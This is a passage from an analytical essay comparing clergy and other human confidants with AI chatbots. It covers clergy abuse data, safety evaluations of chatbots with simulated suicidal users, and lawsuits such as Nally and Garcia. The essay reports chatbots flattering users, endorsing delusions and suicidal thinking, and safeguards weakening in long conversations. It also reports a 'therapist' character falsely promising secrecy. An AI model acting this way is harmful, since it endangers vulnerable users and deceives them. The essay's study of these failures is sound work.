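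The effects were small, and participants knew which group they were in. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment suggests that people ask each other for less when they can ask a machine, but it doesn't show what would happen to someone who lost their only listener. One of the Reddit users in Huang and colleagues' study expected to go back to being alone.

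Sometimes he is right that confiding in his sister would burden her. She may have a newborn baby, a husband in hospital and three missed calls from her brother since Monday. A chatbot that gets him through the night would then spare her that, and he could still call at the weekend. The habit looks more worrying if months pass and he tells nobody. A chatbot could ask when he last spoke to her and how she responded, but it would have only his account of whether she minded, while a pastor who knows them both could ask her.

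## How each kind of advisor does harm

A pastor who knows both a man and his sister is well placed to help or hurt them. Community advisors do much of their worst harm through the qualities people value in them, such as trust, secrecy, long acquaintance and standing. An AI confidant's long memory and warmth can also make it dangerous. A company that runs one model for hundreds of millions of people can spread a mistake much further than a pastor can, but can also correct it much faster.

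### Sexual abuse by clergy

Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse (completed in 2017) analysed claims that 4,444 people had made to Catholic Church authorities between 1980 and 2015. It found that 7% of the priests who served between 1950 and 2010 had been accused of abusing a child. Courts tested only some of these allegations. On average, 33 years passed between the abuse and the claim. In France, an independent commission surveyed about 28,000 adults and estimated in 2021 that Catholic clergy had abused about 216,000 children since 1950, with an uncertainty range of 165,000 to 270,000.

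Parents trusted priests enough to leave children alone with them. A priest's standing also made accusations of abuse hard to believe, and a child from a devout family risked a great deal by making one. Church leaders often kept accusations secret and moved the accused priests to new parishes, where families were unlikely to hear about their past.

Clergy also exploit adults. *The prevalence of clergy sexual advances toward adults in their congregations* (Chaves and Garland, 2009) used a 2008 national survey of 3,559 American adults, who answered the questions about sexual advances privately rather than aloud to an interviewer. Among women who attended services at least monthly, 3.1% reported that a religious leader in their own congregation had made a sexual advance to them since they turned 18. Baylor University, where Garland worked, calculated that this would be seven women in an average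 congregation of 400 adults. The advances may not all have come from the current minister, because the women were reporting on their whole adult lives.

The 3.1% may include some conduct that was not abusive, such as an unmarried minister openly asking a member out. A narrower figure of 2.2% covers only married leaders whose advances did not lead to an openly acknowledged relationship. Both figures leave out women who stopped going to church because of what happened to them.

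According to Christian Century, 92% of the advances took place in secret, and 67% of the offenders were married to someone else. Pastoral conversations are normally private, so a closed door doesn't raise suspicion. A woman who came for help with her marriage may also have told the minister things she could not bear for him to repeat.

Some churches now limit private conversations. Several of the Canadian Pentecostal ministers whom Muthaih and colleagues interviewed avoided counselling the opposite sex, or brought in a spouse or another member of staff. These limits make abuse harder, but a woman whose only minister is a man must either confide in him with a third person present or go without his counsel. Of the 29 ministers interviewed, 24 were men.

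### Harmful religious advice

One of the Pentecostal ministers recalled that in the 1980s, churches told people who were ill that they had "secret sin in their life". Most of the ministers interviewed rejected that view and typically urged people to see clinicians even after an apparent healing through prayer. They were more divided about medication. One was wary of antidepressants because a friend had killed himself after taking them. The ministers had volunteered to talk about mental health, so others in their church may be less favourable to treatment.

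In an online survey published in 2007, the psychologist Matthew Stanford questioned 293 Christians who had approached their church about their own or a relative's mental illness. Most felt accepted, but about 30% described a negative experience, such as hearing that the illness came from demons or personal sin. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Such a remark does more harm from a minister than from a neighbour, because the minister is supposed to know what sin is. Depression often brings guilt, so a depressed person may be ready to believe the minister.

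Clergy have also put abused wives at risk. In the 1980s James Alsdurf surveyed Protestant pastors in the United States and Canada, and about a quarter of those who replied agreed that an abused wife should submit and trust God to stop the violence or help her endure it. Fewer than one in ten replied, and the survey is forty years old. In 2014, LifeWay Research found that 62% of 1,000 American Protestant pastors had responded to domestic or sexual violence by offering couples counselling. This can endanger a wife, because her husband may punish her at home for describing the violence in front of him. Knowing a couple for years could make a pastor more likely to make this mistake, since someone who married them and watched their children grow up may struggle to believe the violence or give up on the marriage.

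Religious leaders also carry out many of the attempts to change people's sexual orientation. John Blosnich and colleagues reported in 2020 on a national sample of 1,518 gay, lesbian, bisexual and other sexual-minority adults in the United States. About 7% had been through such an attempt, and roughly 80% of those said a religious leader had led one. People who had been through an attempt had nearly twice the odds of having considered suicide as those who hadn't, even after the researchers adjusted for abuse and other adversity in childhood. The adjustment may miss some effects of growing up in a hostile family, so the attempts may not account for the whole difference. Parents who trust a minister may bring him a gay child because they sincerely believe he will help.

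Other people never go to the minister because they could lose their place in the community by confiding in him. A man who admits he has lost his faith may lose his friends, and perhaps his job if he works for the church. The Pentecostal ministers had the same problem with their denomination. One said that asking it for help meant going to the person "who could cut off your credentials", and compared it to telling a boss about stealing from the accounts. An AI confidant has no place in the community, which is an advantage for people in this position.

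### Chatbots and suicidal users

Most evidence on how chatbots respond to people in crisis comes from simulated conversations. The broadest recent comparison is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a project of Singapore's media regulator and the safety research organisation FAR.AI. It tested public versions of six products between May and July 2026. A language model played six invented people, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow, at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide and planning it. Each of the 960 conversations ran for 20 turns.

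Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including giving dangerous information, agreeing with hopeless beliefs, and offering the chatbot as a replacement for professional care. The table shows how often a conversation received at least five flags for these behaviours.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
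| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 87% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 93% |

Even the two safest products received at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. Some products became safer as the danger became more explicit, and others became less safe. Between the thinking and planning stages, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% to 10%, but Grok's rose from 65% to 100%.

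Recognizing a crisis did not ensure a good response. Grok fully recognized the danger in 85% of conversations but still received five or more flags in almost as many. The companion apps often listened without judgment, which a user could easily take as a sign of safety, but they were far less likely than the general-purpose chatbots to refer the user to crisis help (5% against 83%).

The exact rates are uncertain. One reply could receive several flags, so there may be fewer bad replies than flags. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations. Two of the six disagreed with the original definition of replacing professional care, the behaviour that increased most in companion apps at the planning stage. GPT-5.4 may also have rated GPT-5.5 too favourably, as both come from the same company. These problems could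 change the order of products with similar scores, but they probably don't explain the gap between 10% and 80% or more.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a single update in October 2025 raised GPT-5's compliance with the company's standards from 77% to 91% on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% on conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests. When it asked clinicians to judge replies, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so some of the replies still counted as failures may be ones that a reasonable psychiatrist would defend.

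### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violated those safeguards. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

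Independent tests from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in at least some models. *TAF-MED* (2026) examined conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves, a lower-stakes subject than suicide. Of 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61% later included unsafe advice, usually at the next turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also found that a safe first reply did not reliably predict whether later replies would be safe. It mentions a Belgian user who talked with a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks, far longer than the 20 turns that Liao and colleagues tested.

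The model bases each reply on the earlier conversation, including its own past concessions. A user may therefore be safer starting a new conversation, even if they value the chatbot for remembering everything. A pastor's judgment can also drift over years of friendship with a man, but the pastor has time away between conversations and may hear from the man's wife.

### Encouraging delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave the models a conversation up to a certain point and had them write the next reply, repeating this throughout 589 stretches that were usually about 19 messages long. Another model judged the replies.

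The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 86% of the replies examined. The rate was 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.4. But newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (50% against 32%), and Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour, such as expressing attachment to the user, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

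GPT-4o's 50% in this test is well below the 86% for the original replies, although GPT-4o wrote most of those too. The researchers chose stretches of conversation where the original replies were harmful, so new replies would probably look less harmful. ChatGPT may also have given the original model instructions or memories that the test lacked, in which case the test would underestimate the danger in everyday use.

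The rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts also rose with conversation length, from 30% to 41% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The sample was only 18 people, all of whom had already come to harm, so these rates do not apply to ordinary users. The judging model's ratings also agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

Part of the cause is probably sycophancy. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites research showing that training on human preferences can favour agreement over truth, and that training models to be warm can make them more likely to confirm mistaken beliefs. AI confidants can also be dangerous when they fail to recognize illness. In an example from OpenAI, someone who has not slept for two nights says they can drive around the clock because they are invincible. In August 2025, ChatGPT might have treated this as play and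 asked curious questions.

### What users report

Simulations and replayed conversations cannot show how often people encounter these failures in everyday use. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54% of participants said that a chatbot had, at least rarely, normalized a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 44% among people who had not had active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 67% among those who had, and 90% among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric unit.

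More frequent chatbot users did not report this more often, so heavy use does not explain the pattern. The most unwell participants may have raised riskier subjects, or the chatbots may have gone along with more of what they said. But only 3% of all participants said their conversations were often or very often harmful or destabilizing. This is somewhat reassuring, but someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed may consider the conversation helpful, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

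### One parish or every user at once

A minister who tells depressed people to repent harms those who come to him, but the harm is local. A family in the next town may have a minister who sends people to a doctor, and a parishioner who doubts the first minister's advice can ask someone else. The harm can still continue for decades, because nobody outside the room hears what he says.

A flaw in a widely used model affects people in many places at once. Someone who asks again, or sends a friend to ask, may get the same bad advice. But the company has a record of many of the conversations and can change the model for everyone. OpenAI's October 2025 update came about seven weeks after the August version of GPT-5, whereas the claims examined in Australia were made an average of 33 years after the abuse.

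Records help only if somebody looks at them. The company controls them, so outsiders may find it as hard to discover a problem in them as in a diocese's files.

Corrections made centrally by an AI company can also fail to reach some users. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 describes some worsening in the model's replies about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own app, and planned to address it in the training of later models. The change to the app's instructions does not reach other companies' products built on the same model. The example also shows that a problem reduced in one model can return in the next.

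The contrast between local and system-wide harm has exceptions on both sides. Churches can spread a mistake through doctrine, as the teaching about secret sin shows, and a bishop who moves an abuser to another parish endangers people there too. Character.AI hosts tens of millions of user-created characters, so a harmful one may reach only a small audience and so go unnoticed.

### How many people a small error rate affects

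OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. In February 2026 the company reported 900 million weekly users, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. If the 0.15% still held, the calculation would be:

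- 900 million × 0.0015 = 1.35 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of them, 13,500 people a week would receive a bad response.

By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a DoNews report citing Bloomberg. At the same rates, that would mean 1.8 million people and 18,000 bad responses.

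The number of people affected depends on whether the 1% refers to people or to replies. If each of the 1.35 million people receives 20 replies, and each reply has a separate 1% chance of being bad, about 82% of people (0.99^20) would receive only good replies. The other 18%, about 246,000 people, would receive at least one bad reply. In practice, one bad reply probably makes another more likely, so the same number of bad replies would go to fewer people but do more damage to each.

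The 1% is an assumption. The 9% failure rate from OpenAI's October 2025 test would not be a sound replacement, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly number of people either, since many people may be in danger for several weeks.

A large total also doesn't show that a chatbot is more dangerous than a person. Nobody knows how often either responds badly, but if the same 1.35 million people confided in human advisors who did so 5% of the time, 67,500 would receive a bad response, five times as many as with the chatbot.

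### Why there is no fair comparison yet

The figures of 3.1% of churchgoing women and 10% of simulated conversations can't be meaningfully compared because they measure different things. Chaves and Garland counted women who had ever received a sexual advance as adults, while Liao and colleagues counted flagged replies to invented people. Researchers also did not know whether such misconduct was more common among clergy than in other respected professions, according to WUNRN's *USA – Many Women Target of Sexual Advances by Faith Leaders* (2009), a reposted news report on the clergy survey.

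The harms also differ in severity. A chatbot cannot rape a child, and counting a rape and a tactless reply as one harm each would hide the most important difference between the two kinds of advisor. But a chatbot's failures can still be serious, because its replies can contribute to a death.

A first step would be to give human advisors the tests that chatbots now take. Trained actors could bring the same made-up problems to ministers, barbers and chatbots, and several clinicians could grade each transcript without being told who had replied. The human advisors would have to agree to these visits in advance, and those who agreed would probably be better than average. This would compare the quality of advice but would not detect sexual abuse. It also might not predict who comes to harm, since Varadarajan and colleagues found no clinical test of general-purpose chatbots that had been shown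 to predict outcomes for high-risk users.

To measure outcomes, researchers would have to follow people who confide in clergy, in AI, in both or in nobody. They would need to record how ill each person was at the start, because chatbots may attract people who are already in more danger or who have been turned away elsewhere. They would also need to ask everyone the same questions about suicide attempts, abandoned treatment, violence at home and sexual exploitation, and check hospital and death records for those who stopped answering.

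The study would have to be large. If serious harm affected 1% of one group and 2% of another, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rarer harms would require many more. The study would also have to protect people who report a minister they still see every week, and run long enough to include those who cannot speak about abuse until years later. Companies replace their models much sooner than that, so researchers would have to repeat the chatbot part of the study with each major version.

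## Accountability for advice

Someone harmed by bad advice may want an explanation, an apology or money, and may want the advisor stopped. Accountability can include any of these, but different people enforce them. A parishioner can ask her priest why he told her to go back to her husband, but only his bishop can remove him from the parish.

### Who can hold an advisor to account

Accountability for advice has five main parts:

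- *Answering to the person advised* means having to face that person and explain the advice.
- *Loss of reputation* means that other people trust the advisor less once they hear about it.
- *Supervision* means that someone with authority regularly reviews the advisor's work, ideally before anybody complains.
- *Professional discipline* means that a licensing board, church or similar body can suspend or expel the advisor.
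- *Legal liability* means that a court can make the advisor pay for the harm.

The table compares five kinds of advisor. The entries on licensing and liability describe the United States.

| | Parish priest | Barber | Lay health worker | Licensed therapist | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering to the person advised | Meets them at church | Meets them at the next haircut | Meets them at the next session | Meets them at the next session | The chatbot replies, but staff rarely do |
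| Loss of reputation | In the parish | In the neighbourhood | In the neighbourhood and the programme | Among patients and colleagues | Among users, investors and the press |
| Supervision | A bishop, who seldom hears what the priest advised | None for advice | Regular, from the programme | Required in training, often optional later | The company's own tests and reviewers |
| Professional discipline | The church can remove him from ministry | His licence covers barbering, not advice | The programme can dismiss her | A state board can revoke the licence | No professional licence to lose |
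| Legal liability | Rare for careless advice, possible for abuse | Rare for advice | Uncertain, and may fall on the programme | Malpractice | Courts are still deciding |

Only the therapist faces all five. The barber answers to almost nobody except his customers, and the lay health worker's accountability depends heavily on how well her programme supervises her. A supervisor who reviews her cases every week may catch a mistake before it does harm, whereas a court gets involved only afterwards.

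Bad advice often does little harm to an advisor's reputation, because people who complain about it have to reveal the problem they wanted help with. For example, a woman can't tell her neighbours that the priest was no help with her husband's drinking without revealing that he drinks.

### Nally v. Grace Community Church

The best-known American attempt to make clergy legally liable for poor counselling ended with the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally joined the church, the largest Protestant congregation in Los Angeles County, as a student in 1974, and he often discussed his problems with its pastors. In early 1979, after a breakup, he became increasingly depressed, and a family doctor prescribed an antidepressant. On 11 March he overdosed on it.

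In hospital, Nally told two pastors separately that he was sorry he had survived. They told nobody, apparently because they assumed the staff knew how he felt. A psychiatrist recommended admitting him to a psychiatric hospital, but Nally and his father were reluctant, so the psychiatrist agreed to treat him as an outpatient.

Nally then stayed with the senior pastor, who encouraged him to keep his psychiatric appointments and sent him to a doctor who was also a deacon of the church. That doctor also recommended a psychiatric hospital, but Nally refused to go. The psychiatrist offered to arrange an involuntary commitment, but Nally's parents declined.

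Eleven days before his death, Nally asked another pastor whether Christians who kill themselves are still saved. The pastor replied that a saved person is always saved, but that it would be wrong to think in those terms. He arranged a physical examination but did not refer Nally to a psychiatrist. When Nally later said he was thinking of seeing a psychologist, the pastor recommended one. Nally killed himself on 1 April 1979, aged 24.

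His parents sued the church and four of its pastors for "clergyman malpractice". They claimed that the church had trained its counsellors badly and that the pastors had been unavailable after the overdose and had discouraged him from seeking professional help. They also accused the pastors of outrageous conduct, partly for teaching him that he would still go to heaven if he killed himself.

The trial judge dismissed the case after hearing the parents' evidence. An appeals court revived it, holding that counsellors who are not therapists, whether religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to professionals qualified to prevent suicide. The state's Supreme Court rejected this duty for several reasons:

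- California courts had previously imposed a duty to prevent suicide only where there was a special relationship, such as a hospital's with a patient in its care. The pastors had no such control over Nally's surroundings.
- The link between the pastors' conduct and his death was "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in the weeks after the overdose, and the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits.
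- A duty to refer could stifle free and religious counselling. It could also deter people from confiding if they feared that someone would commit them to a psychiatric hospital.
- The legislature had exempted clergy from the licensing rules for counsellors. With so many faiths in the state, the court thought it impractical, and quite possibly unconstitutional, to set a standard of care for pastoral counselling.

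The court rejected the duty for "nontherapist counselors in general" and did not rest its decision on religious freedom, so its reasoning would also protect a barber whose customer talks about suicide.

All seven justices agreed that the parents should lose, but two thought the pastors had owed Nally a duty. Justice Marcus Kaufman pointed out that the church employed about 50 counsellors and that roughly half the people they saw came from outside the congregation. One pastor testified that he could treat "any type of emotional problem", and the church's counselling guide listed suicide, deep depression and schizophrenia among the problems a pastoral counsellor could handle. Kaufman would have required such counsellors to advise a suicidal person to see a doctor, but he agreed with the dismissal because these pastors had done so.

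Kaufman's narrower duty avoids most of the majority's objections. A pastor can tell someone to see a doctor without breaking a confidence or having anyone committed, and a court need not judge his theology to check whether he did. The majority also gave no evidence of how many people a duty to refer would deter from confiding. But it left open the possibility of liability for nontherapist counsellors who "hold themselves out as professionals".

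The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Reject ‘Clergy Malpractice’ Claim in Suicide* reported that similar suits in other states had had little success by then. But clergy do not have general immunity. Kaufman cited an Idaho ruling that a church could be liable for invading someone's privacy through marital counselling, and a Pennsylvania ruling that let a man sue over a church's order to shun him. American courts have been more willing to judge betrayals and deliberate wrongs by clergy than the quality of their advice.

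### Answering to the parish and the hierarchy

Clergy therefore answer for careless advice mostly to their community and their superiors. This can work well when other people see the harm and have the power to act. If a minister tells a woman with bipolar disorder to stop taking her medication and she ends up in hospital, her family can complain to the elders, who can stop him from counselling and apologize to her, probably within weeks. If the elders do nothing, the family can leave and tell the other members why. A lawsuit would take years, and after *Nally* it would probably fail in California.

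The same system fails if the woman blames her relapse on weak faith, since nobody else heard the minister's advice. It may also fail if the elders are the minister's friends, or if she would lose all her friends by leaving the church. Members of an independent congregation may have no bishop to appeal to. When a complaint threatens the church itself, its leaders have a reason to hide it, as the abuse inquiries in Australia and France found.

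Professional standards fill little of this gap, since an association's standards have little effect on clergy who choose not to join. In *Nally*, the trial judge would not let a witness from an association of pastoral counsellors testify about its standards of care, partly because the pastors were not members.

RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) contrasts trust in AI with religious trust, which it describes as passing through communities "built on centuries of wisdom and accountability". Long-established churches have more ways to discipline an advisor than most communities do, but the inquiries covered some of the world's oldest religious institutions.

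### Lawsuits over chatbots

AI companies do not answer to a parish, and people who blame a chatbot for serious harm have increasingly gone to court. The first prominent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

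Garcia's claims included defective product design, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. According to a court filing quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company also argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas", and that Garcia had identified no legal duty the company owed.

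In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, and she allowed product claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The title of one account, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, overstates her decision. The case never reached a jury because the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several similar suits.

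*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025. His parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In its answer to the suit, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

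At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* and other suits against OpenAI proceed together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that the judge paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Coordination lets one judge handle the cases' shared questions, such as what evidence OpenAI must hand over, but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

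Plaintiffs suing OpenAI in California allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In four of the suits, the plaintiffs also cite a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide and argue that breaking it would itself count as negligence, as *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* explains.

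These accusations go further than the one in *Nally*, where the appeals court proposed a duty to refer. In one of the coordinated cases, 23-year-old Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time for him to end his life, and the chatbot allegedly sent him a farewell that included the words "you did good". The California court's reluctance to require people to prevent a suicide would not necessarily protect someone who encouraged one.

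OpenAI has made a *Nally*-like argument in a Florida lawsuit, in which a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Newer suits also cover medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI says that ChatGPT often mixed dangerous medical advice with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

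### Malpractice and product liability

Church Law & Tax's *Pastor, Church & Law* defines *malpractice* as failing to use the accepted degree of skill in professional duties and injuring someone as a result. *Product liability* makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defective product. Under strict product liability, which the Raines invoke, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

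Suppose a man says he has given away his dog and won't need his flat much longer, and his listener does not ask whether he is thinking of suicide. If the listener was a therapist, other therapists would testify about what a competent colleague would have asked this man, and her success with other patients would be little defence.

If the listener were a chatbot, the experts would discuss how the company built it. They might ask whether a safer design was available, what the company had found in testing and whether it had warned users. How the chatbot performed with other people could matter a great deal, because they all use the same design. A single bad reply would not necessarily prove that the design was defective.

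Product liability traditionally covers goods rather than services, which is why Character Technologies called its chatbot a service. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts have begun to avoid that dispute by asking whether a particular feature, such as a warning, default setting or safeguard, works like the parts of ordinary products that the law already covers. A missing age check is easier to treat this way than bad advice about a marriage.

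SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The verdict suggests that juries may accept claims about design, but the case was about features that keep people using an app, so it offers little guidance on liability for what a chatbot tells them.

Product liability claims can also cover harm to people who never asked for advice. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate has sued in state court and his estate in federal court. The federal suit claims that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A therapist, by contrast, owes duties mainly to the patient, with exceptions such as the *Tarasoff* duty to protect people a patient threatens.

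The California court in *Nally* left open the possibility that a human counsellor who claimed to be a therapist might lose the protection that the pastors in that case had. This could matter for chatbots that pose as professionals. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot presenting itself as a therapist, it told them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". No ruling in *Garcia* or *Nally* settles whether a company would lose that protection if its chatbot claimed to be a therapist.

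If the product claims succeed, a company could be liable for words that a pastor could say without legal risk. A company whose chatbot told a suicidal man that the saved are always saved might have to defend the chatbot's design before a jury, though the pastor who told Nally much the same did not have to put on a defence.

### The argument from having nothing to lose

Some people would object that suing the company misses the point, because the advisor itself still answers for nothing. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

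1. An advisor is accountable only if others can impose consequences on it for bad advice.
2. Something counts as a consequence only if it costs the advisor something it values, such as income, standing or freedom.
3. An AI has nothing of this kind to lose.
4. Therefore an AI cannot be accountable for its advice.

The argument has some force because an advisor with something at stake has a reason to be careful, and a chatbot has nothing at stake. A barber who persuades a customer to leave his wife may lose that customer and others who know the couple, and he will have to hear their complaints.

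A company can retrain a model to change its behaviour, or withdraw it. That may prevent more bad advice than disgracing a barber would, but it is more like a car recall than a punishment. If a model turned out to value something it could lose, the third step of the argument would fail, although the company would still control what happened to the model.

A chatbot can also produce an explanation and an apology when a user complains. But its explanation may not describe what led to the earlier reply, and the company may have replaced the model since. A pastor may be mistaken or dishonest about his reasons too, but someone who knows him can judge his explanation against years of his behaviour.

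### What the company stands to lose

One objection is that the company behind the chatbot has a lot to lose. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory "headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also attributed its failure to high development costs.

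The people who built a company may lose much less than the company does. Character.AI's founders and dozens of other employees left for Google weeks before Garcia sued, as part of a deal in which Google paid $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia could still name the founders in her suit, but they did not lose their jobs or careers when the company collapsed two years later, and one now works at OpenAI.

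The product may also outlast the company. A firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.AI's brand, apps and models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of earlier claims, as far as the law allows. Someone harmed by the old company's chatbot might then have to seek payment from what remains of that company, while the new owner runs the same chatbot under the same name.

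So a company does have something to lose, and fear of losing it probably makes chatbots safer. But the threat has the least effect on companies already close to failing and on employees who can easily find another job.

### When a stake leads to concealment

A second objection is that having something to lose can make an advisor behave worse. Bishops who hid abuse were protecting a reputation they valued. An invented example shows why a bigger stake does not always help. Suppose a bishop expects that reporting a priest will cost the diocese $600,000 in lost donations. Hiding the case would cost $2 million if it came out, but he thinks there is only a one in ten chance of that:

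- Reporting costs $600,000 for certain.
- Hiding costs an average of $200,000 (one-tenth of $2 million), so a bishop who cared only about money would hide the case.
- If the diocese had twice as much to lose, the figures would be $1.2 million and $400,000, and he would still hide it.
- If the chance of discovery rose above 30%, hiding would cost more on average than reporting.

In this example, raising the chance of discovery changes the bishop's decision, but raising the stake does not. The same calculation applies to an AI company that finds a dangerous flaw in its chatbot. The objection therefore shows that a stake encourages honesty only when outsiders are likely to find out what happened, not that a stake is useless.

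### Logs and the confessional

Chatbot conversations usually leave a record, so outsiders have a better chance of finding out what a chatbot said than what a human advisor said. *Nally* shows how hard it can be to establish what was said without a record. Nally's parents wanted to use a recording of one pastor telling a class that a believer who kills himself will go to be with the Lord. The trial judge excluded it, partly because the class took place long after Nally's death and nothing showed that the pastor had said anything similar to Nally.

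Even the pastors' notes did not settle what they had known. One pastor testified that Nally had already overdosed when he first said he couldn't cope. When a lawyer showed the pastor his own notes, he conceded that Nally had said it before the overdose. The justices still disagreed about what Nally had meant. The majority thought he was talking about living a Christian life, while Kaufman thought the words reasonably suggested suicide. A transcript would have preserved the whole conversation.

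Courts can quickly order a company to produce such transcripts. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. No court could have ordered a priest to disclose what the man had told him in confession.

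Lawsuits can also reveal how the company made its decisions. Chambers notes that even a company that wins may first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments. These could show whether it knew about a flaw, which a transcript alone cannot show.

The same records can expose the people they are supposed to protect. Character.AI's buyer would receive the chat histories of its adult users, though the company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the attorneys general of 42 states had moved to block the sale and said the company's data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company says users' information is moving with the platform so they can keep using their accounts. Someone who confided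 in a chatbot "therapist" that promised secrecy may still find that a firm founded in November 2026 now holds the conversation.

Logs are still an advantage for AI, and probably the strongest answer to the argument. People can use them to establish what the advisor said, which the secrecy of confession prevents by design. But an outsider may have to sue to see the logs, which takes money and evidence.

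### Nobody to confront

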